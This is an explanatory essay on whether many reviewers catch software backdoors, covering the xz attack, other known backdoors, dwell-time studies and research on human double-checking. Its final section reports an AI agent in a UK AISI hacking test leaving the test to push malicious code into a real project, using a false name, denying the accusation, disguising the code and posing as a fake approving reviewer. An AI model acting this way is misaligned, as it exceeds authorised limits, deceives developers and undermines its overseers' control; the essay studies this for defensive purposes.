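Tan published the first release with the backdoor on 24 February 2024. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key take control of certain Linux computers through SSH, the remote login program. Cox dates the planting to the day before the release, while Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious change to 22 January.

Most people get Linux as a distribution, a ready-made system that includes thousands of programs. Many distributions try out new releases in a testing edition before putting them in the stable edition that most servers use. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in XZ Utils* (2024) listed these as having received the compromised software:

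- Debian's testing, unstable and experimental editions
- Fedora Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta
- openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS
- Kali Linux
- Arch Linux

Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Amazon Linux and several other distributions said they were not affected. Receiving the release did not always expose a system to attack. Arch, for example, did not link its login program to xz in the way the backdoor needed.

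Tan lobbied a Fedora developer to include the release. On 25 March an account that had helped with earlier changes to xz asked Debian to adopt a newer version, which also contained the backdoor, and Debian did so two days later. On 28 March Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

A warning had already come on 4 March, when Red Hat's distributions started getting errors about xz from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The backdoor was causing the errors. Tan responded with a supposed fix and then published the newer version, which stopped them. It is normally a good sign when a maintainer quickly fixes a reported problem, but Tan had planted the backdoor.

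### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer who worked on the database program PostgreSQL, was measuring small differences in its speed. He wanted as little else as possible running on his test computer. He noticed that remote login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though they failed immediately because the usernames were wrong.

He traced the extra work to xz, in code that his tools couldn't identify. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor installed and 0.3 seconds without it. He then remembered an odd Valgrind error from his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier. In a comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024), an article on the news site LWN, he wrote that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences."

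Freund told NPR that he was annoyed at first, because he was trying to do something else. For a while he thought he must be wrong. He initially suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then found that the problem came from xz itself. He privately warned Debian and other distributors on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

By then the backdoor had passed several checks. Collin, who worked closely with Tan, is listed as the committer of one related change, which disabled a security feature. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the problem. Packagers at several distributions had accepted the releases. Automated tests had produced errors, but people had accepted Tan's fix. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in the last phase of the attack, most of them with long and credible histories, though there is no record of how many read the affected files.

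A larger project might not have done better. Freund told PostgreSQL's developers that he doubted everyone who could accept changes to the project would notice something hidden in a large change.

### What the experts did after the alarm

In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher and had left a lot unanalysed. Others quickly added to his work. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to check whether a computer was likely to be vulnerable. More findings came in while Freund was preparing the announcement, and he later thanked the many people who had helped.

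Debian returned to an older version on 28 March, and Red Hat told people to stop using Fedora Rawhide immediately. Of the 322 people active in the xz project after the alarm, only five had been active in the phase before it. Collin reviewed nearly three years of changes and, according to a statement he posted as Larhzu (2024), published the final version of his review notes and clean releases on 29 May.

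The response to Freund's warning fits Raymond's formal version of the many-eyes claim fairly well, because a large group understood the problem within days. But Torvalds had said that finding a problem is the bigger challenge, and nearly all of that group arrived after someone had found this one.

The number of people running the new release may also have helped, because the more people use a test version, the more likely one of them is to investigate something strange. Raymond counted beta-testers as part of the crowd, and Freund was effectively one of them. But Freund had something to investigate only because the backdoor slowed logins and caused errors.

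### Other known cases

The table lists eight more backdoors. Dwell time runs from when the harmful code became available. Some entries are packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download and build into their own programs.

| Target | Planted | Dwell time | Who found it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterBase, a database | 1992–1994 | At least six years | Volunteers working on the newly published code | Reading the code |
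| A secondary copy of the Linux kernel's source code | November 2003 | About a day | Larry McVoy, whose company ran the server | An automatic comparison with the main copy |
| UnrealIRCd, a chat server | November 2009 | About seven months | The project's developers | A download that differed from the original |
| Webmin, a tool for managing servers | April 2018 | About 16 months | Özkan Mustafa Akkuş, a security researcher | A search for ordinary vulnerabilities |
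| event-stream, a JavaScript package | October 2018 | About six weeks | Users, including the student Ayrton Sparling | An unexpected warning message |
| PHP, a programming language | March 2021 | A few hours | PHP developers | Routine reading of new changes |
| LiteLLM, a Python package | March 2026 | Hours | A developer who had installed it | A computer that ran out of memory |
| axios, a JavaScript package | March 2026 | About three hours | A security company's automated scanner | A suspicious new component |

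The PHP case is the clearest example of people catching a backdoor by reading new code. Someone submitted two malicious changes under the names of well-known PHP developers, and others noticed the first within hours during routine checks. The changes were blatant, though, like the one made to TCP wrappers in 1999.

The Linux attempt also failed quickly, but an automatic check detected it before any reader did. Developers kept the kernel's main source code in one system and a copy in another for people who preferred different software. An intruder changed only the copy. The check found that the change had no matching record in the main system, and developers then read the change and saw what it would do.

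UnrealIRCd's developers found that someone had replaced the program's download with a backdoored version on some of the sites that distributed it. They did not explain in their announcement why they had checked. They said apparently nobody had noticed for months, even though anyone could have compared the file with a clean copy.

Akkuş presented the Webmin flaw at a conference in August 2019 as an ordinary vulnerability, without recognising it as a backdoor. Webmin's developers then worked out that someone had broken into the computer they used to prepare releases and planted the flaw there. If they had only fixed the flaw, it would probably be in the statistics on accidental vulnerabilities instead of this table.

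As with xz, the original developer of event-stream gave the alleged attacker control of the package. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) reports that the alleged attacker got it just by asking. About 1,600 other packages used event-stream, and people and automated systems downloaded it 1.5 million times a week. At that rate, it would have been downloaded about nine million times in the six weeks before anyone reported the backdoor. Users found the malicious code by tracing the source of a warning about an outdated function.

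### How often did the number of readers matter?

The table and text cover nine backdoors, including xz. People found the InterBase, Webmin and PHP backdoors by reading or searching code. A mismatch between records exposed the Linux attempt and probably the UnrealIRCd backdoor. Odd behaviour in use led people to the backdoors in event-stream, LiteLLM and xz, and an automated scanner flagged the one in axios.

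All three discoveries that started with odd behaviour depended partly on luck. In each case the malicious code had a side effect that the attacker presumably didn't intend, and someone chose to investigate it. The xz discovery depended on luck the most, because the symptom was very small and Freund happened to be measuring processor use.

Extra readers made the most obvious difference with InterBase, whose backdoor was found only after Borland published the code. Webmin is weaker evidence, since one outside researcher found what thousands of users had missed. The PHP team caught its backdoor because someone on the team routinely read new changes, and there is no sign that a larger team was needed.

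The number of readers clearly mattered in one of the nine cases and may have mattered in another, but the number of users probably mattered in more of them.

Checking records for mismatches doesn't require a large crowd, so it might seem a more reliable way to catch an adversary. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested an automatic version of this check in *A Difference Without a Distinction*. Some package releases carry a signed record of how the project produced them. pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, has an optional setting that blocks a new release if its record is weaker than an earlier release's.

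Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of the releases, which came from the five incidents in which the package already had such records before the attack. If the attackers had prepared for the check, they could probably have gotten 15 of those 17 releases past it.

The rule also raised false alarms. It flagged 60 harmless releases within 90 days of the incidents, most of them from LiteLLM, which had adopted the records only after its own incident. In a separate test, it blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular JavaScript packages. A single legitimate security fix caused 14 of the 16 blocks, because a developer had published it by hand and its record looked like one from a thief's release.

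### When experts were suspicious but nobody acted

Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on, shows that extra reviewers can achieve little when the people in charge don't act on a warning. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted it, and the US standards agency, NIST, approved it in 2006.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference that the method could contain a backdoor. Whoever had chosen certain constants in it might hold a secret that would let them predict the supposedly random numbers. Shumow and Ferguson could not show that anyone held such a secret. NIST did not advise people to stop using the standard until six years later, in September 2013, after news reports about leaked NSA documents.

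Juniper, which makes network equipment, added Dual EC to its ScreenOS firewall software in 2008, after the warning, but used its own constant in place of the suspect one. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's constant with another. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code.

ScreenOS was closed software, so outsiders couldn't have caught the intruder's change by reading its source code. But experts had publicly identified the weakness in the standard's design more than four years before the intruder exploited it. The standard had enough capable reviewers to find the problem, but they had no proof of bad intent and no authority to make NIST or Juniper drop the method.

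The axios attack involved a similar but much shorter delay. According to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*, the security company Socket's scanner flagged the malicious component within six minutes, but the flag triggered no automatic response. The attacker then published the harmful axios release, which people took a few hours to remove.

### How long backdoors usually last

Larger datasets give a better idea of how long malicious code typically goes unreported than a few famous cases do. Ohm and colleagues studied 174 malicious packages, published between 2015 and 2019 in public collections for JavaScript, Python and Ruby. On average, 209 days passed before someone publicly reported a package. The median was only 67 days, because a minority of packages lasted much longer than the rest. The longest-lasting, an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over, went unreported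 for 1,216 days.

Most of these packages were not backdoors in established software. About 61 per cent imitated the name of a real package to catch people who mistyped it. Such packages may have few users to notice a problem. One package that stole login keys went undetected for nearly a year. It was discovered after the attacker published a second package that referred to it.

Attacks on established packages often come to light much sooner. In Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was two and a half days. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives similar times of about three hours for axios and four for Nx, a programming tool that attackers compromised in August 2025.

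The attacks after 2019 were different, so these figures don't mean that detection became hundreds of times faster. Many of these attackers had little reason to wait, because someone with a stolen account may lose it at any moment, and even a few hours of access to a popular package can produce many victims. Datadog points out that malicious code takes longer to find if it doesn't run during installation. Automated scanners have also improved, but the figures can't separate that improvement from the change in tactics.

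*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) examined 651 malicious packages and found that popular ones tended to last fewer days, possibly because they had more users. This is some of the most direct support for the many-eyes claim in data on deliberate attacks, but it is only a correlation. Security companies may watch popular packages more closely, and attackers may use more conspicuous methods on them. About 20 per cent of the malicious packages had lasted more than 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads.

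Even many downloads don't guarantee quick discovery. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a Python package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed available from March 2021 to November 2024, and people downloaded it 37,100 times.

Because dwell times are short, some programmers recommend a "cooldown", a waiting period before installing any new release. William Woodruff looked at ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). In Santos-Grueiro's data, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases.

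A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait. Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on less careful users to get hacked first. The criticism is fair when victims raise the alarm, as the developer with the crashed computer did for LiteLLM, but it applies less to scanners like Socket's, which can examine a release before anyone installs it. Neither victims nor scanners would necessarily have helped with xz, whose backdoor went undetected for about a month longer than the usual one-week wait.

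Discovery doesn't always end the danger. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious packages for the Go programming language and found that many remained available through a separate download service long after their source code had disappeared from GitHub. Dwell times measured only up to discovery leave out this period.

### The backdoors missing from the record

All of these figures leave out backdoors that nobody has found, so they count only the adversaries' failures. Drawing conclusions from such an incomplete sample is a form of survivorship bias, although the usual examples involve studying only successes.

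Nobody can calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many backdoors were never found. Suppose that adversaries plant 100 backdoors. People find 45 within a week and five more over the next few years, but never find the other 50. A table of known cases would have 50 entries, 90 per cent of them found within a week. If adversaries had planted 1,000 backdoors and people had found the same 50, the table would be identical, but the catch rate would be 5 per cent instead of 50.

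The bias also makes recent dwell times look too short, because a dataset can't include backdoors that nobody has found yet. Ohm and colleagues last updated their collection in January 2020, so they could include a package from late 2019 only if someone had reported it within weeks. They also left out most of the 469 malicious packages they had identified, because they could no longer obtain the code.

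The table is also biased towards backdoors that cause visible problems, such as slow logins or crashes, because people are more likely to notice them. Odd behaviour exposed three of the nine cases above, but it wouldn't necessarily expose a third of all backdoors.

Some of the cases missing from the table would count in reviewers' favour. A maintainer who rejects a suspicious change may never find out that it was malicious, and has little reason to publicise the rejection. The table may therefore understate how many backdoors reviewers stop just by reading the code.

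To measure a catch rate, someone has to plant flaws and count how many are caught, as the researchers did in the voting-machine experiments. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to submit a handful of deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel without telling its developers. The developers objected strongly when they learned of the research, and in April 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the university.

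The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that kernel developers had caught or ignored all of the invalid submissions. This result from a real project is encouraging, but it covers very few attempts. Even if reviewers had stopped five out of five, the probability of detecting each change could have been as low as about 55 per cent. The board also grouped ignored submissions with caught ones, and ignoring a flawed change keeps it out of the kernel but doesn't show that anyone noticed the flaw.

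Developers also re-reviewed 435 earlier contributions from the university. They judged 349 correct, found 39 that still needed fixing, and found another 25 that later changes had already fixed. The board did not treat these faults as sabotage, but at least 64 faulty changes, about 15 per cent of the total, had passed the kernel's normal review.

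## Why can a second reviewer add less than expected?

A second reviewer often adds less than the simple formula predicts because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. The shortfall can grow because people search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything, and some relax when they know a colleague is checking the same work. Psychologists have studied both effects, mostly with tasks that resemble looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in X-rays.

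### People miss what they rarely see

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It is a concern in breast screening, where only three or four of every 1,000 North American women screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Backdoors are probably much rarer than that among the changes a maintainer sees.

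People may miss rare targets more often because, after repeatedly finding nothing, they give up sooner on each image and need more convincing before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, finding that much of the effect came from people whose attention had drifted, and that drifting made them slower. If this also happens in code review, a reviewer may spend a long time on a change without looking at it properly.

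Regularly finding common items doesn't necessarily keep people alert to the rarest ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The players seemed to adjust to how common each item was. A reviewer who finds ordinary bugs every day could likewise be poor at finding backdoors.

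Real screeners can do very badly against people trying to get past them. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite a miss rate of up to 95 per cent for airport screening. The figure comes from undercover government testers, who got banned items past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The rarity of banned items was probably only part of the problem, since the testers also chose what to carry and how to hide it.

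If one person misses 30 per cent of rare targets, two people whose misses are independent should together miss only 9 per cent. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested pairs as one of seven possible remedies for missed targets. According to Peltier and Becker, neither working in pairs nor being forced to respond more slowly improved the detection of rare targets. The only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

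Later evidence on pairs is more favourable. In an experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays), pairs missed fewer of the rare cancers than individuals did. The benefit was the same whether or not the two readers sat in the same room. A second searcher can therefore fail to help, as the 2007 result shows, but this isn't a general rule.

Reviewers' individual ability may matter more than their number. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study of 141 students, scores on tests of memory, attention and personality, and on a short search task with common targets, together explained more than half of the variation in how well people found rare ones. People who did better generally searched for longer before giving up. A project that could identify such people might gain more from one of them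 than from several average reviewers.

### Do people miss the same things twice?

A second look helps most if the first miss was due to chance. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested whether misses were due to chance by asking people to find a letter T among many Ls. They showed people the same images twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. If something about the image had caused a miss, people would usually miss the same T again.

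People missed clear white letters on a plain grey background almost entirely at random. A later test used letters of varying brightness on a mottled background that roughly imitated a mammogram. People still missed the high-contrast letters mostly at random, but they tended to miss the same faint ones twice, even though those were visible.

Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) made the search harder in a different way, by crowding some of the letters together (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*). People missed 31 per cent of the crowded targets. Their repeated misses scored 0.30 on a scale from zero (purely random) to one (fully determined by the image). At that miss rate, a score of 0.30 implies that a person who looks twice would miss about 16 per cent of the targets both times, compared with 10 per cent if the misses were random. A second look would still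 catch about half of what the first one missed.

These experiments tested the same person twice, so they don't show how often two people would miss the same target, which might be less often. But the letters that people kept missing were the faint ones, which are a reasonable comparison for a well-hidden flaw.

### Relying on the other person

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a group than alone. In early experiments, people pulled a rope less hard or clapped more quietly when others joined in. People tend to loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is good at the task, and when everyone is doing the same thing. All three conditions can apply to double checks.

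*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier research on checking tasks and finds mixed evidence. In two aviation studies, pairs of people noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In experiments with a simulated chemical plant, people who shared the job of checking an automated system each checked less than people working alone, and in one experiment the pairs together checked no more of the system's decisions than one person did. In interviews, hospital staff who double-check drug doses said that the second check can weaken each person's sense of responsibility, that people skip it when they are busy, and that they defer to senior colleagues.

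A second reviewer may be less careful if they know the first has an excellent record. In an experiment on checking documents for errors, people spent less time and missed more errors when a very reliable colleague had already checked the text, but not when the first reader had been less reliable.

Cymek ran two experiments, each with about 60 participants, who searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E. Only one image in ten contained one. Some people worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Their computers weren't actually connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

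In the first experiment, the second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent. Two typical solo inspectors with independent misses would have found about 64 per cent. The pairs did slightly better than that because their members happened to have higher individual detection rates. Using those rates, the predicted figure is about 73 per cent, just above the actual result. The second inspector therefore added nearly as much as independence would allow, and nobody appeared to loaf. The pairs also raised almost twice as many false alarms as people working alone, though both raised very few.

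In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session, and then the fictional partner missed all nine remaining targets. The second inspectors found 34 per cent of the targets that their partner had missed, much the same as the 36 per cent that solo inspectors found. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. Solo inspectors spent 7.6 seconds, and the difference between them and the second inspectors was small enough to be chance.

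This is reassuring about simple tasks that people do one at a time. But second inspectors cut their effort much more in a similar experiment where they did other jobs at the same time, which is closer to a maintainer's working day. Pairs still found more defects than individuals.

Effort is also hard to judge from the outside. In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people inspected circuit boards either alone or after a fairly reliable robot had marked the defects it found. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups examined nearly all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. The people who worked with the robot seem to have looked in the right places but with less attention, which a record of who opened which file would not show.

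### More guards and less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument from individuals to organisations in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities, and experts told Congress that still more were needed. Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make a facility less secure.

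The first reason is what engineers call a common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For guards, the most worrying cause is an insider. Each new guard might stop an attack but might also be an attacker who has a uniform, keys and knowledge of the defences. If one guard in 1,000 would help thieves (an invented figure), a force of 10 has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 per cent chance. If a single insider can defeat the whole system, the larger force may be riskier. The xz software project had this problem because its second maintainer was the adversary.

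Sagan's second reason is shirking, the organisational version of social loafing. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. A company might move dangerous material more often because it has more guards, or a software project might accept larger and less readable changes because two people must now approve them.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that adding guards could backfire in further ways, including by making guards feel less like valued members of a team. Interviews with guards and other information suggested that such effects had already appeared at some US nuclear power plants after regulators ordered tighter security. But Bunn also noted, as Sagan had accepted, that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Adding guards could still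 bring a substantial benefit.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but the size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions. For a code project, the important assumption is how much damage one dishonest reviewer can do. A reviewer who can only comment on changes adds much less risk than one who can approve them alone.

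Some organisations do run overlapping checks successfully. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how US aircraft carriers did it. Accidents were rare, even though landing planes on a ship is dangerous and the crews were young and changed constantly. People on the flight deck continuously exchanged information over several channels, repeating and confirming what others had told them, and even junior sailors could stop a landing if something looked wrong.

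The carriers are good evidence that redundancy doesn't inevitably make people lazy, but their crews had advantages that code reviewers lack. They practised the same operation many times a day and usually saw within seconds whether it had gone well, whereas someone who approves a backdoor may not find out for years. The crews were also mainly guarding against accidents, so they could generally believe what their colleagues told them.

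### What second readers find in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reading takes staff time and may lead to more recalls, which are requests for women to come back for further tests. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

The effect on recalls depends on what happens when the readers disagree. Taylor and Potts (2008) found in their review, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, that double reading detected more cancers overall but also increased recalls. When programmes settled disagreements by arbitration, such as by asking a third reader, they still found between 2 and 15 per cent more cancers than with a single reader, and recalls fell by 4 to 8 per cent. Arbitration avoided extra false alarms because somebody looked into each disagreement instead of automatically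 recalling the patient.

Still, the gain is modest, though worthwhile for a disease that kills people. If single readers found four cancers per 1,000 women, an 8 per cent increase would mean about one more for every 3,000 women screened. Radiologists can miss up to 30 per cent of cancers, and at that rate a second reader with independent misses would find 30 per cent more. Some of the shortfall may come from arbitrators who wrongly dismiss a correct suspicion, as the inspection meetings at Lucent may have done. The rest is probably because radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. The results also vary between studies. Cymek cites one that found no gain from a second reader and another in which the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found.

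Recent studies with AI suggest that adding a different kind of reader is valuable. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The two radiologists together found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three found 269. Adding the AI to the two radiologists found 19 more cancers, while adding the second radiologist to the other pair found only eight more. These figures exclude cancers that all three missed.

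A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, two read the riskiest, and the radiologists could see what the AI had marked. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, with 44 per cent fewer readings. False alarms hardly changed, at 1.5 per cent of women against 1.4 per cent.

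The radiologists in MASAI did better with less double reading, which is evidence against simply maximising the number of readers. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of sorting. Sorting may have helped by putting most of the cancers into a small pile, where they were no longer so rare. Sorting might not work as well against an adversary who, unlike a tumour, can adapt to the system and could try to make a planted flaw look low-risk so that it gets only one reader.

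### Making the second look count

A project can easily keep the reviewers' judgements separate by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded one. Cymek mentions a breast-screening study in which second readers who hadn't seen the first result found marginally more cancers, with slightly more false alarms. In a pull request, however, the second reviewer usually sees the author's explanation, the first reviewer's comments and perhaps an approval before reading any code. This encourages the trust in the author that the Pvote reviewers remarked on.

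Keeping reviewers separate doesn't help with flaws that both would miss on their own. To catch those, the second reviewer needs different training or a different method, as with the AI in ScreenTrustCAD or the students who tested railway software instead of reading it.

When targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that people were right to find nothing, which may lead them to stop looking sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the prevalence effect only when people received feedback. Falsely telling people that they have missed targets makes them find more, but Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which it also made them raise more false alarms.

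Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans so that screeners see threats more often. A software project could similarly plant harmless test flaws, with the maintainers' consent, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Reviewers would then know there was something to find, and the project could use the test flaws to measure its reviewers' detection probability.

The choice of test flaws would matter a great deal. In recent search experiments, occasional test targets with feedback reduced the prevalence effect, but the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared in the tests. Reviewers who practise on one type of planted flaw may improve little at finding others, and the measured detection rate would apply only to the types tested. An adversary who learned which types were tested could plant a different one.

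## What happened when an AI agent tried to get malicious code accepted?

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a small open-source project to accept malicious code. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the agent's hacking skills and had not asked it to attack anyone outside the test. AISI could read everything the agent did, so the case shows both the adversary's and the reviewers' sides, which is rare for backdoors.

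### A test with the internet switched on

AISI measures hacking skills on simulated networks, where an agent has to break in and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, it ran this exercise 122 times, using seven models and two networks. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The public can't get the models without those filters, but AISI wanted to measure the most they could do.

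AISI counted 19 actions that agents took on the live internet without its authorisation, across ten of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warned against using these totals to compare the models, because AISI had not shown that the two worked under matching conditions. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

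AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also overstepped when their instructions were correct. They had not been told either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a developer whose email domain matched a record in the simulated network. The developer had nothing to do with AISI, but the agent wrongly concluded that planting code in the developer's program, a network scanner called myNetwork, would get it into one of the test machines. It submitted a malicious pull request under a false name and, according to The Hacker News, spent 34 hours trying to get it accepted.

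### Who noticed

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had no tie to the project. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), that he had applied for more than 20 summer internships without success. He was looking for GitHub projects to contribute to, hoping to impress employers, when he came across the pull request. He saw that it contained hidden malware and posted a warning on the project's page.

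The agent denied the accusation, writing "I don't think your warning is fair" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It changed the code to make it look harmless and, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. The agent then used a second account to pose as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany who used the program. "Brandt" claimed to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong with it.

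Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it. The results confirmed his suspicion. He also found that the agent had set a trap in another of the developer's projects. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the pull request "for security reasons."

AISI found out separately, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, on the morning of 28 July. Staff started checking within minutes, found the pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

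The agent had replied to Demir, so he must have posted his warning before AISI stopped the runs. But Demir and AISI made their discoveries independently. AISI didn't know that its agent was on GitHub, and Demir thought he had caught a human hacker.

### How much credit the crowd deserves

In one respect, this is what the many-eyes claim predicts. The code was public, and a stranger read it and warned about the malicious change before it reached any users. AISI would have found the pull request on 28 July anyway, but without Demir's warning the maintainer might have accepted it by then.

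The maintainer might have rejected the code without Demir's help. In its summary, AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code and mentions separately that a member of the public tested it. Reuters gives Demir a larger role, reporting that he was the first to warn about the code and that the maintainer later agreed with him. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer.

Demir's discovery also owed a lot to chance. He wasn't a regular reviewer of the project and was there because he needed something to put on his CV. In the published accounts, he and the maintainer are the only real people who examined the change. That makes the case better evidence for letting outsiders read code than for having many reviewers, because one outsider was enough and nothing suggests that another would have examined the change.

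One catch in one attempt is weak evidence about the catch rate. If projects like this one caught only 5 per cent of such changes, there would be a one in 20 chance of this result. This case has less of the survivorship bias that affects lists of known backdoors, because AISI went through all 122 runs afterwards and should have found any malicious pull request that had succeeded. AISI said its investigation found no resulting harm in the real world.

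AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and the outcome depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The agent also moved quickly, using accounts with almost no history, whereas the person behind the xz backdoor spent more than two years earning the project's trust. But The Hacker News reports that the agent adapted to its reviewers, going through three versions of the malicious code and replacing one with the next when someone objected.

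### Reviewers who don't exist

Anyone who counted opinions in the myNetwork discussion would have wrongly concluded that the change was safe. Apart from the maintainer, three accounts commented on its safety. Two said it was safe and one said it wasn't, but the agent ran both accounts that called it safe.

False reviewers, which the adversary controls, are a more basic problem than correlated misses because they will never report the planted flaw, however many other bugs they report to look convincing.

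Under the simple formula, ten reviewers who each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a flaw will together catch 97 per cent of flaws. If the adversary controls seven of the ten accounts, only three real reviewers are left, and the figure falls to 66 per cent. If the project rejects changes by majority vote, those three can't block the malicious change even if they all see the flaw.

Fake reviewers can also make the real ones less effective. People put in less effort when they believe a reliable colleague has already checked something, and a confident approval from a stranger may have a similar effect. If that approval halved each real reviewer's chance of noticing the flaw, from 30 to 15 per cent, at least one of the three would notice it only 39 per cent of the time.

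In the myNetwork case, Demir had already found the malware when the second account, a false reviewer, appeared, so it was too late to make anyone careless. The false reviewer instead turned his warning into a disagreement in which he appeared to be outnumbered by people who knew the program better. This nearly persuaded Demir himself, who began to doubt his correct conclusion. Someone less stubborn, or with more to lose from a false accusation, might have withdrawn the warning.

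A project can protect itself by counting only reviews from people it already knows. That would have excluded both of the agent's accounts, but also Demir, so a sensible rule would let strangers object but would not count their approvals. This rule doesn't help if the adversary becomes a trusted member, as happened at xz after several apparently invented people pressed the maintainer to hand over some of his authority.

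The stronger protection was that Demir could run the code and see what it did. With a subtler flaw, such as the possible backdoor in Dual EC, experts may only be able to show that something looks wrong, so the number and standing of the people who disagree matter again.

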